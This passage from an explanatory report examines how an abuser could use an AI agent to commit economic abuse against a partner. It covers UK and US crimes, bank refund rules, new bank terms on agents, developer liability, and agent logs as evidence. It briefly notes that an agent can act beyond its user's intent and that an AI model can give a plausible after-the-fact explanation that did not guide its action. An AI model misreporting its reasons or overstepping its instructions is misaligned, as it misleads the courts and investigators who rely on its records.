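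These methods would intrude on many customers' privacy and often produce poor evidence. A customer may sound stressed because she is overdrawn, and the voice behind her may be her teenage son's. Voice analysis would also reveal nothing about Ruth if an agent made the call. Restrictions on particular actions are a better place to start because they require far less information.

A customer whose account is closed on weak evidence may be unable to receive wages or pay rent, and closing a joint account can also leave the victim without money. Even a correct decision can be dangerous. A survivor in the design project compared holding abusers to account to "poking an angry bear with a big stick", and Garrett warns that freezing an abuser's account or reducing his credit limit after a disclosure may lead him to retaliate.

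An agent could also lead a bank to punish the wrong person. If Daniel's agent used Ruth's login to send abusive messages, the bank's records would show Ruth as the sender, and the bank might close her account. As another survivor pointed out, abusers also sometimes present themselves as victims. Before closing an account, a bank should establish who controlled the agent and have trained staff review the evidence. In the meantime, the bank could disconnect the agent or block the harmful action, which would be easier to reverse than a closure.

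Before a bank acts against an abuser, Garrett advises checking with the survivor that doing so is safe. She also recommends that the bank base the action on its own terms, not on what the survivor disclosed. For example, if Daniel's agent had broken a rule that applied to all agents, the bank could cite that rule without revealing that Ruth had asked for help.

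## Who is liable, and what can the affected person recover?

The person who tells an AI agent to take someone's money is the most clearly liable, but he may have no money left to repay her. The affected person may get a refund from her bank sooner, provided she did not give the abuser or the agent her login. The agent's developer is the hardest to claim against, because the affected person usually has no contract with it and no court appears to have decided such a case.

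### Crimes the instructing user may commit

Controlling or coercive behaviour is an offence in England and Wales under section 76 of the Serious Crime Act 2015, with a maximum sentence of five years. Prosecutors must prove that the abuser behaved this way repeatedly or continuously towards someone personally connected to him, that it had a serious effect on her, and that he knew or ought to have known it would. A serious effect means that she feared violence on at least two occasions, or suffered serious alarm or distress that substantially affected her daily life. Since April 2023 the offence has also covered former partners who live apart.

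Agents raise a new question about whether a single instruction can count as repeated behaviour. Suppose Daniel gives one instruction in March, and his agent refuses Ruth's purchases every week until June. The better view is that he behaved continuously, because he left the agent running when he could have stopped it, though he might argue that he acted only once. If the agent reported each refusal to him, he would also struggle to claim that he could not have known the effect on her. No court has tested these points.

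A defendant has a defence if he believed he was acting in the other person's best interests and behaved reasonably in the circumstances. This protects some carers, but someone who made the other person fear violence cannot use it.

A single theft would not meet the test of repetition, but it may be another crime. The Fraud Act 2006 covers dishonest false statements made for gain, including those submitted to a "system or device" with no human involved. It would therefore cover a loan application that Daniel has his agent send to an automated lender in Ruth's name. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 applies to someone who "causes a computer to perform any function" to get access he knows he is not authorised to have. Telling an agent to log in to Ruth's sole account fits that description well, but if Daniel used his own login to their joint account, the Act normally would not apply. Most American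 states have no offence of coercive control, so prosecutors there would have to use laws against fraud, identity theft, stalking or unauthorised computer access.

A person who commits economic abuse through an AI agent should still be responsible for it. Criminal law already treats someone who uses an unsuspecting person to commit a crime as the offender, and an AI agent is not a legal person who could be held liable instead. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants in civil cases who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute whether they caused the harm or could have foreseen it.

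Responsibility is less clear when an agent does something its user did not intend. If Daniel asks the agent to reduce household spending and it cancels Ruth's card, he may not have meant to harm her. But if he finds out and leaves the card cancelled, that is his own decision.

A conviction does not automatically return the money. An English criminal court must consider ordering compensation, but it takes account of what the offender can afford. Ruth could also sue Daniel or raise the loss in a divorce, where she may first have to prove who owned the money.

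### When a bank must refund a transfer

In the United States, Regulation E implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which covers debit cards and electronic transfers. It defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the consumer starts without actual authority, and from which the consumer receives no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer "furnished" her card, passcode or other means of access. The regulation's official commentary adds that if that person takes more than she agreed to, she bears the whole loss until she tells the bank that the person no longer has permission.

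If the affected person reports an unauthorised transfer in time, the bank must refund most of it. Mondaq's *The Next AI Frontier* puts the usual limit on a customer's loss at $50 for credit cards, which a separate law covers, and up to $500 for debit cards. A debit card customer can lose more if she does not report the transfer within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it. Someone whose partner hides her statements could easily miss that deadline.

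The UK equivalent is the Payment Services Regulations 2017, under which a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and a record showing that someone used the customer's login does not necessarily prove consent. The customer has up to 13 months to report the payment, but she may have to bear the full loss if she deliberately or through gross negligence failed to protect her login.

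The table applies these rules to an agent that transfers money to Daniel. In the second and third rows, Daniel connected the agent to Ruth's sole account using a passcode he knew.

| How the agent got access | United States | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth connected it to her own account | Probably authorised until she tells the bank to end its access | Probably authorised if the payment was within the authority she gave |
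| Daniel used a passcode he had watched her type | Unauthorised | Unauthorised, so the bank should normally refund her |
| Daniel used a passcode she had once given him | Probably authorised until she tells the bank he has no permission | Disputed: she did not consent, but the bank may argue that she appeared to give him authority or was grossly negligent |
| Daniel connected it to their joint account with his own login | Authorised | Usually authorised |

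In the first case, Ruth may have connected the agent because Daniel threatened her. Under the American commentary, a cash machine withdrawal is unauthorised if someone forced the customer to make it, and so is a transfer by someone who obtained the customer's card or code through robbery or fraud. A passcode obtained by threats resembles one obtained by robbery, but the commentary does not mention a victim forced to connect software. The UK's reimbursement scheme for bank transfer fraud covers people who were tricked into paying, so it probably would not help someone who paid because she was afraid.

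Ruth might also have connected the agent willingly, and Daniel might then have used their shared tablet to instruct it. The bank could argue that by giving the agent access, she authorised whatever it did. She could reply that she never gave Daniel any authority. Regulation E's exception refers to a "person", which includes a company but not software, and no court appears to have decided how the exception applies in a case like this. Engadget argues that a bank would owe nothing because handing a login to an agent is voluntary. That may be right when someone hands over her own login, but it does not follow when her partner hands it over.

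In the second case, Ruth's refund depends on how Daniel learned the passcode. That was perhaps years earlier, and she may have no evidence of how it happened. If she once gave it to him, privately telling the bank that he no longer has permission should protect her from later losses in the United States, even if she leaves the passcode unchanged to avoid alerting him. It would not recover money he had already taken.

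When a joint holder connects the agent, Ruth's claim is normally against him, not the bank.

These refund rules don't cover a cancelled card, a lowered limit or months of monitoring, because no money has left the account. In the UK, she could complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service that the bank treated her badly, but the awards described earlier were £200 and £250.

### How American banks changed their terms

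More's *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* reports that JPMorgan's new agreement, which took effect on 27 October 2026, prohibits outside services, including AI tools, from using customers' logins on the bank's digital platforms. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the effective date of an update under which customers who give an agent access authorise everything it does. But JPMorgan Chase's *Digital Services Agreement* (2026) already contained that rule in March, and made customers responsible for monitoring their agents and for any actions that exceeded their instructions. The bank had therefore shifted the risk to customers months before it announced that it would block agents.

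Bank of America's *Online Banking Service Agreement* (2026), effective 19 October, allows the bank to act on instructions from any authorised signer on a joint account. When a customer first sets up online banking, the bank links all of their eligible accounts, including joint ones. If Daniel gave an agent his login, the agent could reach the joint account without any action by Ruth. In separate advice that More quotes, the bank warns customers not to share logins with AI tools and holds them responsible for the resulting activity.

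Citi added a section on AI agents to its terms in November. According to More, the bank can treat an agent's actions as authorised even if the agent misunderstands its instructions, exceeds them or leaks the login to someone else, subject to applicable law. Customers take on no extra liability when they use Citi's own AI tools, according to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*. Citi's older *Terms & Conditions* already treated any access with valid codes as authorised, "regardless of the identity of the individual" using them.

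PNC updated its terms on 18 November, according to Under30CEO (2026). EURweb's *Major Banks Warn About AI Access to Customer Accounts* reports that the new agreement takes effect in December and stops outside agents from making transactions unless the bank specifically permits them.

Wells Fargo has not banned agents outright, but from 24 November it may treat requests made through an outside AI tool as the customer's own, according to its *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026). Customers are also responsible for what other people do with access the customer has allowed, including through the bank's own AI tools. A woman who had let her husband manage her account could therefore also be held responsible for what he did through the bank's assistant.

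### What the terms mean for someone who never chose the agent

Most of these rules apply to customers who gave an agent access. JPMorgan's clause begins "If you permit", which does not describe Ruth if Daniel connected an agent to her account without asking her. But the same agreement makes her assume the "entire risk" of improper use of her login and makes the bank's records binding unless they are clearly wrong.

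A bank cannot use such clauses to remove a consumer's rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. The Act requires the bank to prove that a disputed transfer was authorised, and Regulation E's commentary bars agreements from raising a customer's liability above the legal limits. The greater danger is that bank staff will reject Ruth's claim by citing the terms, and she will not know she can challenge them.

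The agreement could help Ruth in one way, because JPMorgan Chase asks customers to report immediately if they believe an AI system has accessed, or may try to access, their accounts without permission. She could report the agent without having to prove that Daniel is abusive. National Law Review advises banks to have staff record the agent's name and provider, and to be able to change login credentials and reset registered devices on request. Banks should offer this to anyone whose account an agent has entered, including a customer who cannot name the agent because she did not install it.

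The terms could be worse for joint holders. In Citi's older agreement, "you" means all the customers on a joint account. If the new section uses the same definition, the bank could argue that Ruth authorised an agent that only Daniel chose. That would matter most if the agent overdrew the account and the bank asked her to repay the overdraft.

Ruth may also have to take her case to private arbitration. JPMorgan's agreement lets either side send most disputes about its digital services there, unless the customer opts out within 60 days of accepting the agreement or uses a small claims court. The arbitration clause defines "you" to include everyone listed on the account. Another clause requires customers to cover the bank's losses if a third party sues over something done with their login. If Daniel's agent used Ruth's password to harm someone else, the bank could try to recover its costs from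 her, although a court might refuse to enforce the clause against a victim.

Officials think the law on authorisation and liability may need clarifying, according to The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026). Any new rule should distinguish a customer who connected an agent from one whose partner connected it.

### Can she claim from the developer?

Daniel has a contract with the agent's developer, but Ruth usually doesn't. In English law, she could enforce his contract only if it expressly allowed her to or was meant to benefit her. The developer can suspend Daniel for breaking its usage rules, but Ruth normally can't force it to.

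The affected person could sue the developer for negligence, but courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss, or for harm that someone else caused deliberately. Her case would be stronger if she had told the developer that an agent was using her login and the developer had let it continue, because the developer could not then claim that the harm was unforeseeable. No court appears to have decided whether a developer owes a duty to a user's partner, even after such a warning.

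Product liability law is a poor fit for financial losses from economic abuse. A new EU directive expressly covers software, including AI, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It compensates people for damaged property, lost data and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, but not for money taken from an account. The UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 also excludes purely financial loss, and it is unclear whether the Act covers software.

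Data protection law may cover monitoring, which the refund rules leave out. In the UK, Ruth can claim compensation, including for distress, if a developer used her personal data unlawfully. The developer would probably rely on the "legitimate interest" basis described earlier.

Banks may have stronger claims than victims do. JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of Use* treats using AI agents designed to get around the bank's access controls as unauthorised entry. If the bank sued a developer over this, it would be protecting its own systems, and Ruth might receive nothing.

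### What an agent's log could prove

If an agent signs in with Ruth's password, the developer's log may be the only record that connects Daniel to a transfer from her account.

Suppose a log records an instruction from Daniel's profile at 07:42 on 3 June to cut Ruth's card limit to £50 "until she stops going out". The agent made the change a minute later.

| Part of the log | What it could help prove | What it leaves open |
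|---|---|---|
| Daniel's profile | The instruction came from his account | Who was holding the device |
| The instruction | The agent did not choose the change itself | Whether Ruth had agreed to it |
| The times | The instruction came just before the change in the bank's records | What was happening between them at home |
| The reason | He wanted to restrict her movements | Whether he followed it with threats |

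The reason could be especially valuable in a prosecution as evidence that he knew how the change would affect her. An explanation the agent produced afterwards would be weaker evidence, since an AI model can give a plausible reason that did not guide its action. Investigators should therefore ask for the original instruction and the record of each step, as well as any summary.

Daniel and the developer hold this log, and Daniel may be able to delete his copy. In the UK, Ruth can ask the developer for her personal data, and it must normally reply within a month. The developer may have trouble identifying her in someone else's account, and can sometimes withhold information that is also about Daniel. She should ask it not to contact him, although it may not agree. A court can order Daniel or the developer to disclose more, and the police can seek the log in a criminal investigation.

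In an American divorce, Ruth's lawyer could demand the log from Daniel. Getting it from the developer may be harder, because federal law stops some online services from giving the contents of communications to private litigants. It is unclear how far that law covers agents' logs. In either country, a lawyer should ask the developer early to preserve the log, since the developer may otherwise delete it before the case ends.

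An abuser could also use the agent's log against the victim. Daniel could give instructions from Ruth's profile, or tell the agent that "we agreed" to a change so that the record would support his account later. Courts should therefore check the log against evidence of which device was used, where each of them was and who received the money. If Ruth has her own agent, Daniel might demand its log in the divorce and present her secret savings as dishonesty. He could also learn from it where she now lives, so before anyone hands it over, her lawyer should ask the court to restrict what he can see.
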